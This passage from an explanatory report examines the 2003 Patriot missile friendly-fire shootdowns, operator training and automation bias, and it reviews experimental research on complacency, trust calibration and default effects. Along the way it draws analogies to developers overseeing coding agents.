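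The core of the warning therefore predates the shootdowns by about nine years, though its tone was milder than his later accounts suggest. In 1994 he called automation essential to air defense because there was too little time for anything else. He proposed a low-cost simulator for research on how to divide the work between operators and the computer, including arrangements in which operators could hand tasks to the computer and take them back. Few people were likely to read the report, because the Army gave it no primary distribution except to a government technical archive.

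Official reviews of Patriot did not address the problem either. In 2007, after an Army manager asked how twenty years of human-factors work had missed it, Hawley went through the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s. He found no discussion of whether operators could effectively supervise the automation or of the greater expertise they would need. The reviewers had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. When a test did reveal poor human performance, they often called it an isolated training issue that could be fixed later, but it usually wasn't. Hawley also criticized his own profession, writing that "we as a community" had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room".

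This omission supports his claim that the institution paid no attention. It also means the official assessments do not record the argument he remembers having in 1992, and he gives only his own side of those conversations.

### Nine months to qualify

To catch the computer's mistakes, an operator has to understand both the air battle and the computer. But automation seems to make the job easier, so organizations are tempted to give it to people with less experience. Operators without that knowledge have little basis for disagreeing with the display and tend to accept what it shows.

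*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compares how much preparation the Army gave its crews with the preparation given to Israeli Patriot officers and to American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports.

| Job | Time to qualify | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | Four months of courses, then as little as four months in a unit |
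| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit |
| US air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice |

The gap is large, but the comparison is rough. The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and the Israeli total includes general officer training. Hawley and colleagues do not present either longer program as the right answer, and they give no error rates to show whether Israeli crews make better decisions. Controllers also practice on real traffic every working day, while a Patriot operator may go a whole career without facing a hostile missile.

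The Israeli program differed in its training and testing as well as its length. New officers spent a further year in their unit, with extensive simulator training, before joining crews on alert. Qualified operators took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

American crews, by contrast, qualified mainly by performing set procedures. The Army trained them for air battles much as it trained them to set up a launcher, as a sequence of steps that an examiner could check. This worked for launcher setup, but a trainee could pass every step of an air battle drill without understanding what was happening. Success in the drills also convinced crews and commanders that they were ready for combat. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some targets, but according to Hawley, this information was not included in training or operating procedures, so crews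 never learned to look for those errors.

The Army's personnel system made matters worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions and then moving them on. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes very high turnover in Patriot units. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of this, but much of it came from routine personnel rules that moved operators before they became proficient.

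There is good evidence that crews' preparation was too short for the job by 2003, but much weaker evidence that the Army had cut it after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after the war. In 2007, however, he had described drills as the traditional training method and complained that training had failed to grow as Patriot became more complex. He gives no course lengths for the 1990s in either account.

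### A "warm body" at the controls

Systems such as Patriot have operated since roughly the late 1990s under a legal requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says the requirement has never had a clear definition and has had little effect on how the Army develops or uses air defense systems. Officials could declare it satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a decision to shoot or hold fire must come from conscious problem solving, not from uncritically accepting the computer's recommendation.

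People had positive control in both 2003 shootdowns by the looser standard, since operators were at their consoles and could intervene. The F/A-18 launch clearly fails the stricter standard, because the tactical director had not yet decided to fire. The Tornado launch is harder to judge, because the crew probably chose to launch but had learned to trust the system.

An inspector can quickly confirm that a console has an operator and a way to stop an engagement, but finding out whether the operator can recognize a false track takes realistic testing, and the Army did too little of it. According to Hawley, developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's known classification errors, but no test verified this. The errors were therefore accepted because an operator was present, even though the operator might be unable to catch them.

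### Reforms after the shootdowns

In 2004 the commander at Fort Bliss, Major General Michael Vane, asked how crews could "establish vigilance at the proper time" in a job he described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. His question led to the Army Research Laboratory's review and several years of work on reforms.

Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. It added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to query the system about a target's classification. It also added more oversight to the chain of people and equipment that leads to a launch.

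Some units had continued to keep their launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire. A software change added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevented this without the disadvantages of standby, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal. With Weapon Safe on, an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order like the one in the F/A-18 case would no longer be enough to launch a missile.

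The Army also tried moving the decision to a larger team. Previously, two people in a battery's control station, or their counterparts at battalion headquarters, handled engagements. A proposed Fire Coordination Center at the battalion would work more like the combat information center on a Navy cruiser, with a fuller view of the airspace. The designers still had to show that the added information improved decisions and that the team could decide in time.

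A 2006 test of new Patriot software and the coordination center had discouraging results. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that the crews finished their training without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. Even so, Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. After another test a few years later, the Pentagon's director of testing reached the same conclusion about training as the Army's evaluators. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

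Part of the reason was bureaucratic. If testing revealed a fault in the equipment, the program manager had to submit a plan for correcting it before release, and an independent evaluator tracked the work. For a fault in the training, the evaluator could notify the responsible command but not require a response. Equipment therefore improved faster than training. When the laboratory demonstrated a course built on closely coached practice, the Army let units acquire the additional simulators but made little effort to adopt the coaching, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still not much longer than before.

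### The cost of taking away the authority to fire

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed the strictest response. It took away the units' authority to fire on their own and required specific permission from its controllers for each shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

Air Force controllers had a wider picture of the airspace than an isolated battery did, and they were more likely to know where friendly aircraft were. In the F/A-18 case, if the operators had needed to justify the shot to someone who had the radar aircraft's report, they might have learned of the mistake.

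Following the rule took time. Bertuccelli estimates three to four minutes for the flight of one Iraqi missile and 50 to 100 seconds for the crew's part of an engagement. That leaves 80 to 190 seconds for everything else, including the request for permission, the interceptor's flight and any delay before the radar detects the missile. Hawley thinks that such timelines are often too short for the rule to be practical, and that it effectively removed Patriot from combat.

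The rest of the 2003 war never tested the restrictions, but they could have led to many deaths. At Dhahran, a single Scud killed 28 people, more than nine times as many as died in the two shootdowns. Under a mass attack, even a knowledgeable crew could fall behind if it insisted on approving every shot. Hawley considers this kind of excessive caution a mistake too, and he still supports near-autonomous operation against large missile salvos.

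### Rival explanations

Hawley is often the only public witness to this history, so even explanations that compete with his often have to rely on his account. Other sources support important parts of it. The British inquiry found that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot, and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Hawley's published reports also document the problems he saw in later tests. But a retrospective account cannot show how many batteries used automatic mode during the 1990s, or that better training would have changed either crew's decision. He may also have misremembered small details. In 2017 he recalled that his air defense project had ended in late 1992, while his 1994 report describes work on the same subject until September 1993, though he may have meant a separate project.

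The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is a more fatalistic explanation. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly. Such systems need central control to handle fast-moving trouble and people on the spot who understand the system to handle unexpected trouble, and an organization cannot fully provide both. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents. The F/A-18 case fits the theory if interference between radars did create the false track. The Tornado case fits badly because, as *Machine Failing* points out, operational testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The theory also does not easily explain why the Army went from avoiding automatic mode to depending on it.

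Research on high-reliability organizations studies groups that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centers. They keep looking for small errors and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet this standard, and their drills and rapid turnover support his view. *Machine Failing* questions whether more experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The southern battery that reportedly examined the flight data and held fire in 2003 is a counterexample, though that crew had more time. A better objection to this comparison is that many of the organizations studied could put safety ahead of other goals, while a missile battery will fail at its job if it always waits for certainty.

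Human authorization can also fail, as it did with Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship as an attacker might. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the software misidentified the target and people believed it.

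The Navy responded with more than ten years of research on training. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that crews needed to practice adapting to ambiguous situations and to train as teams. *Machine Failing* traces the error further back, to the display. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to work out the change themselves during a fight by comparing altitude readings from different moments.

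McCarthy analyzed the Tornado shootdown with a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization sets limits for the level below and needs feedback to know whether those limits are working. Accidents tend to happen when somebody's understanding of the system no longer matches how it behaves. Leveson also holds that systems drift toward higher risk over time, and that warning signs can reveal the drift before an accident does. The Patriot's history fits this description well, since the close calls of 1991 and the later test results were warning signs that did not change what crews learned. But the method can fit almost any organizational failure, so it is better at finding contributing causes than at ranking them.

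In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the deeper cause was the way the military buys software. It typically fixes the requirements at the start, has a contractor build to them, and brings in operators for testing near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Congress's audit office likewise found that the Army went ahead with producing Patriot after tests identified major problems.

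Ding looks for accidents that the other theories cannot explain, such as those caused by a known fault that better training could not have fixed. Dhahran comes close, since the specialists understood the timing error and had already written the correction. The Tornado case is less clear, because the Army neither fixed the known classification problem nor taught crews about it, and doing either might have helped. For contrast, Ding describes the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from early on, and when it had trouble with the number of flights, they fixed it within 12 hours. But one success with a planning tool is weak evidence about missile software. Ding's Patriot case also draws heavily on Hawley's writing and interviews, so his agreement with Hawley is not independent confirmation.

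Software acquisition explains why Patriot reached its crews with known faults that the Army had not corrected, but not why the Army came to rely on automatic mode despite them. If Hawley is right about the early guidance, the Army had the same brittle logic in 1984 and chose to leave it switched off. Commanders could have returned to that policy at any time without buying new software, and they reportedly barred fully automatic launcher modes after the F/A-18 shootdown, while the war was still going on.

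## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Patriot's history cannot show whether a better-trained crew, or the same crew in semi-automatic mode, would have held fire in 2003. Experiments come closer to an answer because researchers can give several groups the same task and change one feature of the automation. Most participants have been students using simulators. The results support much of what Hawley says about operators who trust their software, but they are a weaker guide to preparing people to catch its mistakes.

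### Twenty minutes with an automated monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either about 88% or about 56%, and switched between a high and a low rate every ten minutes for others.

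After about 20 minutes, the participants with the unchanging routine were much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine kept changing caught about four-fifths. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Complacency took only 20 minutes to develop in this experiment, although Hawley attributes it to long periods of success. It even affected some people whose automated routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Steady performance by the automation and a second task were enough to cause it. Developers who write in one window while a coding agent works in another are in a similar position, as is a Patriot operator with a radio to listen to and a queue of other tracks.

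### Overlooked events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two errors that people can make with an automated aid. An omission error is failing to respond to an event because the aid didn't announce it. A commission error is following the aid's recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes their experiment, in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The flight instruments were always correct, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes.

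The students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the test events. Those with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events that it failed to announce. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took that action about two-thirds of the time.

A score of 97% without help also means the task was easy and the aid could add almost nothing. The experiment measured the harm an aid does when it is wrong, but it was a poor test of whether people are better off with one overall. Patriot crews, by contrast, could not have tracked a ballistic missile without the computer. The students also had a dependable way to check the advice, unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado. The operators in the F/A-18 case had one too, a key that showed a target's speed.

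In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill. They first showed participants pictures of the harm done by drone strikes to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw a quick series of aerial images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot's opinion before making a final choice. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in more than half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

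Some of this deference was reasonable, because the images had disappeared and nobody had told the participants that the robot was guessing. If they had assumed that the robot judged independently and was as accurate as they were, a disagreement should have left them undecided. Instead, they reversed their answers more often than not, treating the robot as the better judge with no record of its performance to support that.

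Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. A second person at the console is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if both people see the same label.

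### Regaining control after a failure

Once operators notice that the automation has failed, they still have to work out what is happening and act. This requires what researchers call situation awareness, which includes perceiving the relevant facts, knowing what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. In an early experiment by the engineer Mica Endsley and a colleague, an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, made the decisions in a navigation task. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that participants had been following the program's answers instead of working through the problem themselves.

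*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) tested finer divisions of work between people and computers. Thirty students watched colored boxes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the center, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. Kaber and Endsley split the job into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and tried ten ways of assigning these parts to the student, the computer or both.

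Two of the combinations resemble Patriot's firing modes. In "Rigid System", the computer generated the options, the student chose one, much as a Patriot operator does in semi-automatic mode, and the computer carried it out. In "Supervisory Control", the computer did all three while the student helped to monitor, as in automatic mode. While everything worked, performance did not differ significantly whether the student or the computer chose. The students got through the most boxes when they planned and chose, and the computer helped to carry out their choices.

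During some trials the automation failed three times, leaving the student in full manual control for a minute. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that having the computer carry out the chosen action helped students most in normal conditions but left them worse at taking over after a failure.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports the experiment closest to the Patriot question. Pilots did a tracking task and a display-monitoring task by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In the fully automated condition, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In the partly automated condition, the computer did the first two steps and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on the monitoring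 task. This is some evidence that requiring consent keeps people more alert in general. But the monitoring task was separate from targeting, so the result does not show that pilots would have noticed when the computer picked the wrong target.

Single experiments of this size are easy to overinterpret. A team including Linda Onnasch and Christopher Wickens combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

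| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The team calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation helps during routine operation but makes failures worse. Results varied considerably around the averages. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

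The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that analyzes information and automation that helps choose an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. But only two of the six measured that performance, and both came from one Berlin laboratory, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

If the boundary is real, it matters for any system that asks a person to approve what the computer has chosen. Patriot's ranked queue and a coding agent's permission prompt both involve the person after the computer has done most of the choosing, and these experiments suggest that people start to lose their ability to take over at that point.

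The main challenge to this research comes from a study of nuclear plant operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator with different amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and did no worse when something failed. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

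Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had simulated the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the computer support kept working, and a system that helps people manage faults should be expected to help with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings did show the expected problems with staying in the loop.

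The point about the valve is persuasive, and it is the one most relevant to Patriot, because the 2003 failure was in the software that labeled the targets. The nuclear experiment provides little evidence about that kind of failure. But the reply only removes a piece of contrary evidence, and it acknowledges that the question remains open for professionals doing complex work.

Research on cars is unsettled too. In one simulator experiment, drivers responded much later to critical events when the car had been steering and holding its speed, perhaps because they were waiting for an alarm. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found that drivers using partial automation looked away from the road much more often or had an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to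 that of manual driving.

### Training with an aid that fails

The Army knew that Patriot misclassified some targets but did not train its crews to expect these errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether such training would help. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss a fault, while the others only heard that it might fail.

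Participants who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. They had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm when something was wrong, but this did not make them suspicious of its diagnoses.

A companion experiment, also with 24 participants, used an aid that gave advice on diagnosing and managing faults. The researchers measured checking directly by recording which information each participant looked up to verify the advice. Many participants did not look up enough to verify it, and those who followed false advice tended to have checked least. Experiencing failures of the aid during training significantly reduced this complacency but did not eliminate it.

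These results conflict less than they seem to with the claim in Parasuraman and Manzey's review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Making an error less common is easier than preventing it, and experiencing a failure is different from being warned about one. A lecture on the Tornado and a simulator session in which Patriot labels a friendly aircraft as a missile may therefore have quite different effects. If the Berlin results carry over, crews would also need to practice on false labels, since practice on missed targets would teach them to suspect missed targets instead. However, two experiments with 24 people each are weak support for a training program.

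In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how experience with an automated aid builds up. Groups used the aid for different lengths of time before it failed, and for some participants this was the second failure. Failures had a stronger influence than successes. This is encouraging for trainers, because they can stage a failure in an afternoon even though they cannot undo years of smooth operation. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last in a unit where the software then works well for months.

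Training also cannot fix every cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" leads people to the wrong remedy, because it suggests that operators trust too much and need to be told to trust less. They describe several mechanisms behind the same error, and later work from the Berlin laboratory supports this account. Some people who followed false advice had not looked at the contradicting information, while others had looked but discounted it or failed to take it in. A rule that operators must open a particular display would help only those who had not looked.

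### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss avoided, is greater than the cost of checking:

*chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose a developer spends a dollar's worth of time checking each action of a coding agent. The check catches half of all errors, and an ordinary error costs $100 to repair. If one action in 20 is wrong, each check saves $2.50 on average (1/20 × 1/2 × $100), so it is worth the dollar. If the agent improves until only one action in 2,000 is wrong, each check saves only 2.5 cents on average, so the developer should stop checking.

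Now suppose that one error in a hundred destroys something worth $1 million. The average error then costs about $10,100, and each check again saves about $2.50, even at the lower error rate. The developer should keep checking but is unlikely to learn this from experience. At 100 actions a day, an error occurs about every 20 working days, but a million-dollar error occurs only about once in eight years, and until then skipping checks appears to save time.

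Whether a check saves more than it costs also depends on how carefully the developer looks. If attention slips until a check catches one error in 20 instead of one in two, it saves only about 25 cents, which is less than it costs, even with the million-dollar error included. Better targeting would help more, because if the developer could identify the 1% of actions that could cause such a loss, a careful check on each of those would save about $250.

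For a missile crew, the main drawback of a check is delay. Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 killed three friendly airmen, so a check that caught half of the mistaken shots would have saved about 0.14 lives per engagement. But nine of the 11 targets were real missiles, and a delay could let some through. If each of those killed 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, the check would cause more deaths than it prevented once the delay let through more than about 0.6% of the real missiles. If each killed one person on average, that threshold would be about one in six. The case for requiring consent therefore depends heavily on how long consent takes and what the missiles are likely to hit.

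The engineering psychologist Neville Moray used similar reasoning to criticize the research on complacency. A person watching several displays will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they check each display as often as they should. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to show that the person checked less often than was best given the error rate and their other work, not just that they missed a failure. By this standard, a developer who stops checking because only one action in 2,000 is wrong, and no error costs more than $100, is behaving efficiently.

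The Berlin experiments partly address this objection. They recorded what participants looked up, so they showed incomplete checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. But they used complete verification as the standard, which may be excessive when other tasks are waiting. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants whose routine kept changing caught far more failures than the others, although both groups had the same duties. Unless those participants flew worse as a result, the others could have checked more with little harm to their other tasks.

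Moray's objection is strongest when the malfunctions are simulated, because a student who misses one loses almost nothing, so even a small effort to check may not be worthwhile. Such a student may be sampling efficiently and might check more in a real cockpit. The objection is weaker for Skitka's commission errors, since the students only needed to look at a reliable instrument before acting on the aid's advice.

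### Rejecting good automation

People can also trust automation too little. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its performance justifies. A Patriot crew that ignores a correct missile warning is as badly calibrated as one that believes a false warning, and its mistake may lead to more deaths.

False alarms are a common reason people ignore automated systems, and designers often cause them by overlooking the base rate. If one radar track in 1,000 is a missile, software that detects 99% of missiles but also flags 1% of everything else will flag about ten harmless objects for each real missile. Operators who learn to doubt such an alarm are being sensible, but they may also doubt it when it is right. The commanders who held fire when fifteen missile tracks appeared at once in 2003 were probably right, but a sixteenth track from a real missile would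 have put them in serious danger.

People may abandon automation after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than they do. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which participants could base their forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgment. Those who had watched the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. This fits Reichenbach and colleagues' finding that failures count for more than successes. Too many staged failures in training could therefore teach crews to reject a system that is usually right, so the simulator should include cases in which the software appears wrong but is correct.

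Both errors appeared in a survey experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, and some received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. Participants were also influenced by descriptions of the aid as highly competent or thoroughly tested, which is roughly how the Army described Patriot to its crews.

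This pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could leave people trusting it more than they should. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people through training, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways from those who know a little.

### From students to missile crews

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, and experts doing a realistic version of their own job in only three. None of the experiments included training with a first failure of the automation. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the results, but with only three experiments on experts, it was unlikely to detect a difference.

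Trained crews might do better than students in a simulator, because they know what normal operation looks like and have reasons to care that no experimenter can reproduce. They might also do worse, because the Army had rewarded them for speed and, unlike the students, they could have been killed if they hesitated over a real missile. Higher stakes would probably make people check more when they have time, but could make them accept a warning faster when they believe they are the target.

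The experiments are also much shorter than real operations. Participants in the 1993 experiment spent two hours at the simulator and saw the automation fail repeatedly. A Patriot operator may spend months on alert without a real engagement, and a developer may approve thousands of harmless actions before a damaging one. Researchers need failures to be frequent enough to measure in an afternoon, so these experiments probably underestimate how far vigilance falls when failures are very rare.

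More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning do not expect results from simplified tasks to predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they, like Perrow, think differ in kind from simple ones. This is too pessimistic about automation bias, which has been found among radiologists as well as students. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also lists harm outside the laboratory, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Their doubt is better founded for specific numbers, since nobody can use the 59% from Skitka's simulator to estimate how often a Patriot crew would miss an error.

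To measure how the default firing mode affects fratricide, the Army would have to put qualified crews in realistic simulators, randomly assign them to semi-automatic or automatic mode, and include both enemy missiles and friendly aircraft that the software has mislabeled. The Army's 2006 test recorded simulated fratricides, but the public account doesn't compare the two modes, so it can't show how many of those aircraft a different default would have saved.

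## Experiments on preselected options and repeated warnings

A default can affect safety by influencing which mode people use, since the mode determines whether they must approve each action or can only stop it. Psychologists have mostly studied how defaults influence people making a single choice for themselves, such as whether to become an organ donor. A developer, however, may supervise hundreds of agent actions a day under one setting. The closest evidence on that kind of supervision comes from airline pilots in simulators and from computer users who repeatedly see similar warnings.

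### Organ donation under two defaults

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group was told to imagine moving to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and another to imagine a state where people were donors unless they opted out. A third group had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one mouse click. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default. Compared with having no default, the opt-in default cut agreement almost in half, while the opt-out default did little to raise it.

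Official figures from European countries differed even more. Between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to donate in the opt-in countries, against 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries. But the opt-out figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donations by only 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people.

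*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt even on that gain. It compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. After the switch, deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people (7%), too little to distinguish from no change, and living donors fell by 4.6 per million (29%). Deceased donors increased by about five per million in Argentina and Wales but decreased by more than three in England. Three of the six countries switched during the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes their results harder to interpret.

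Registrations exaggerate the effect partly because relatives in all six countries could, at least at first, still refuse a donation whatever the register recorded. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that Dutch families agreed in 60% of the cases where doctors approached them in 2021 and in 56% in 2025. The peak under opt-in was 48%.

Güntürkün and colleagues attribute the fall in living donors to a belief that the new policy had already secured enough organs. In their surveys and experiments, people who held this belief were less willing to donate a kidney to a friend or a stranger. Similarly, developers whose agent comes with automated review turned on by default might see less need for backups and isolated test environments. This is only an analogy, but anyone measuring the effect of a new default should also measure the precautions people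 drop because of it.

### Average effects and publication bias

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out defaults. The average effect, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them), was 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, that meant a difference of 27 percentage points.

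The effect varied widely between studies. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. The standard deviation between studies, roughly calculated from the published confidence interval, is about 0.6, nearly as large as the average effect. An army or a software company therefore cannot use the 27-point figure to predict the effect of its own default.

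Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on environmental choices, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about the environment. If so, a default should have more influence on a developer trying an agent for the first time than on an officer who already has strong views about automatic fire.

Published averages can also be too high because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated their average. Their checks suggested that the missing studies were those with large effects, though they warned that one of the tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

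Other researchers reached a much more negative conclusion about nudges, a wider group of techniques that steer people's choices without removing options. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects and found an average effect size of 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reduced that average to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, their correction lowered the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. They considered the evidence for this category inconclusive and did not report a separate estimate for defaults.

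*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the research-methods blog Replication Index, objects that such corrections assume the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the observed effects were positive, so under that assumption the average could be near zero only if researchers had obtained many negative results and never published them. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Using only the positive results, the blog estimates an average of 0.37 after its own correction (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60). This estimate counters the claim that successful nudges were all flukes, but it excludes the failures, so it is a poor forecast for an untested default.

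The statistics blog Data Colada considers averages of such different studies meaningless, with or without a correction. The data support this objection, since one of the largest effects came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that nudges may work under some conditions but that researchers have barely identified which ones.

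Defaults clearly change some choices. They did in the organ donation experiment, even though participants could change the default with a single mouse click. Researchers disagree about how large the effect usually is, but a missile crew or a developer differs from the average participant in ways that could matter more than the size of the correction to the estimated effect. Knowing why defaults work is therefore more useful than knowing their average effect.

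### Advice, effort and the reference point

People may stay with a default because they take it as advice. This effect depends on who set the default and whether people trust them. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders judge how strongly each study's design suggested a recommendation, and defaults had more influence where the suggestion was stronger. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

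On this account, a developer who installs an agent and finds automated review turned on will conclude that the company considers it safe enough for ordinary work. People will also infer something from a change of default, even if they never read the announcement. The effect should be stronger for a Patriot operator, who inherits the firing mode from a superior and has been taught by the Army to trust the system. But a unit's standing procedure is an order, so an operator may obey it without believing it is good advice. An experimenter could separate obedience from belief by telling only some operators which mode the commander preferred, then letting all of them choose freely.

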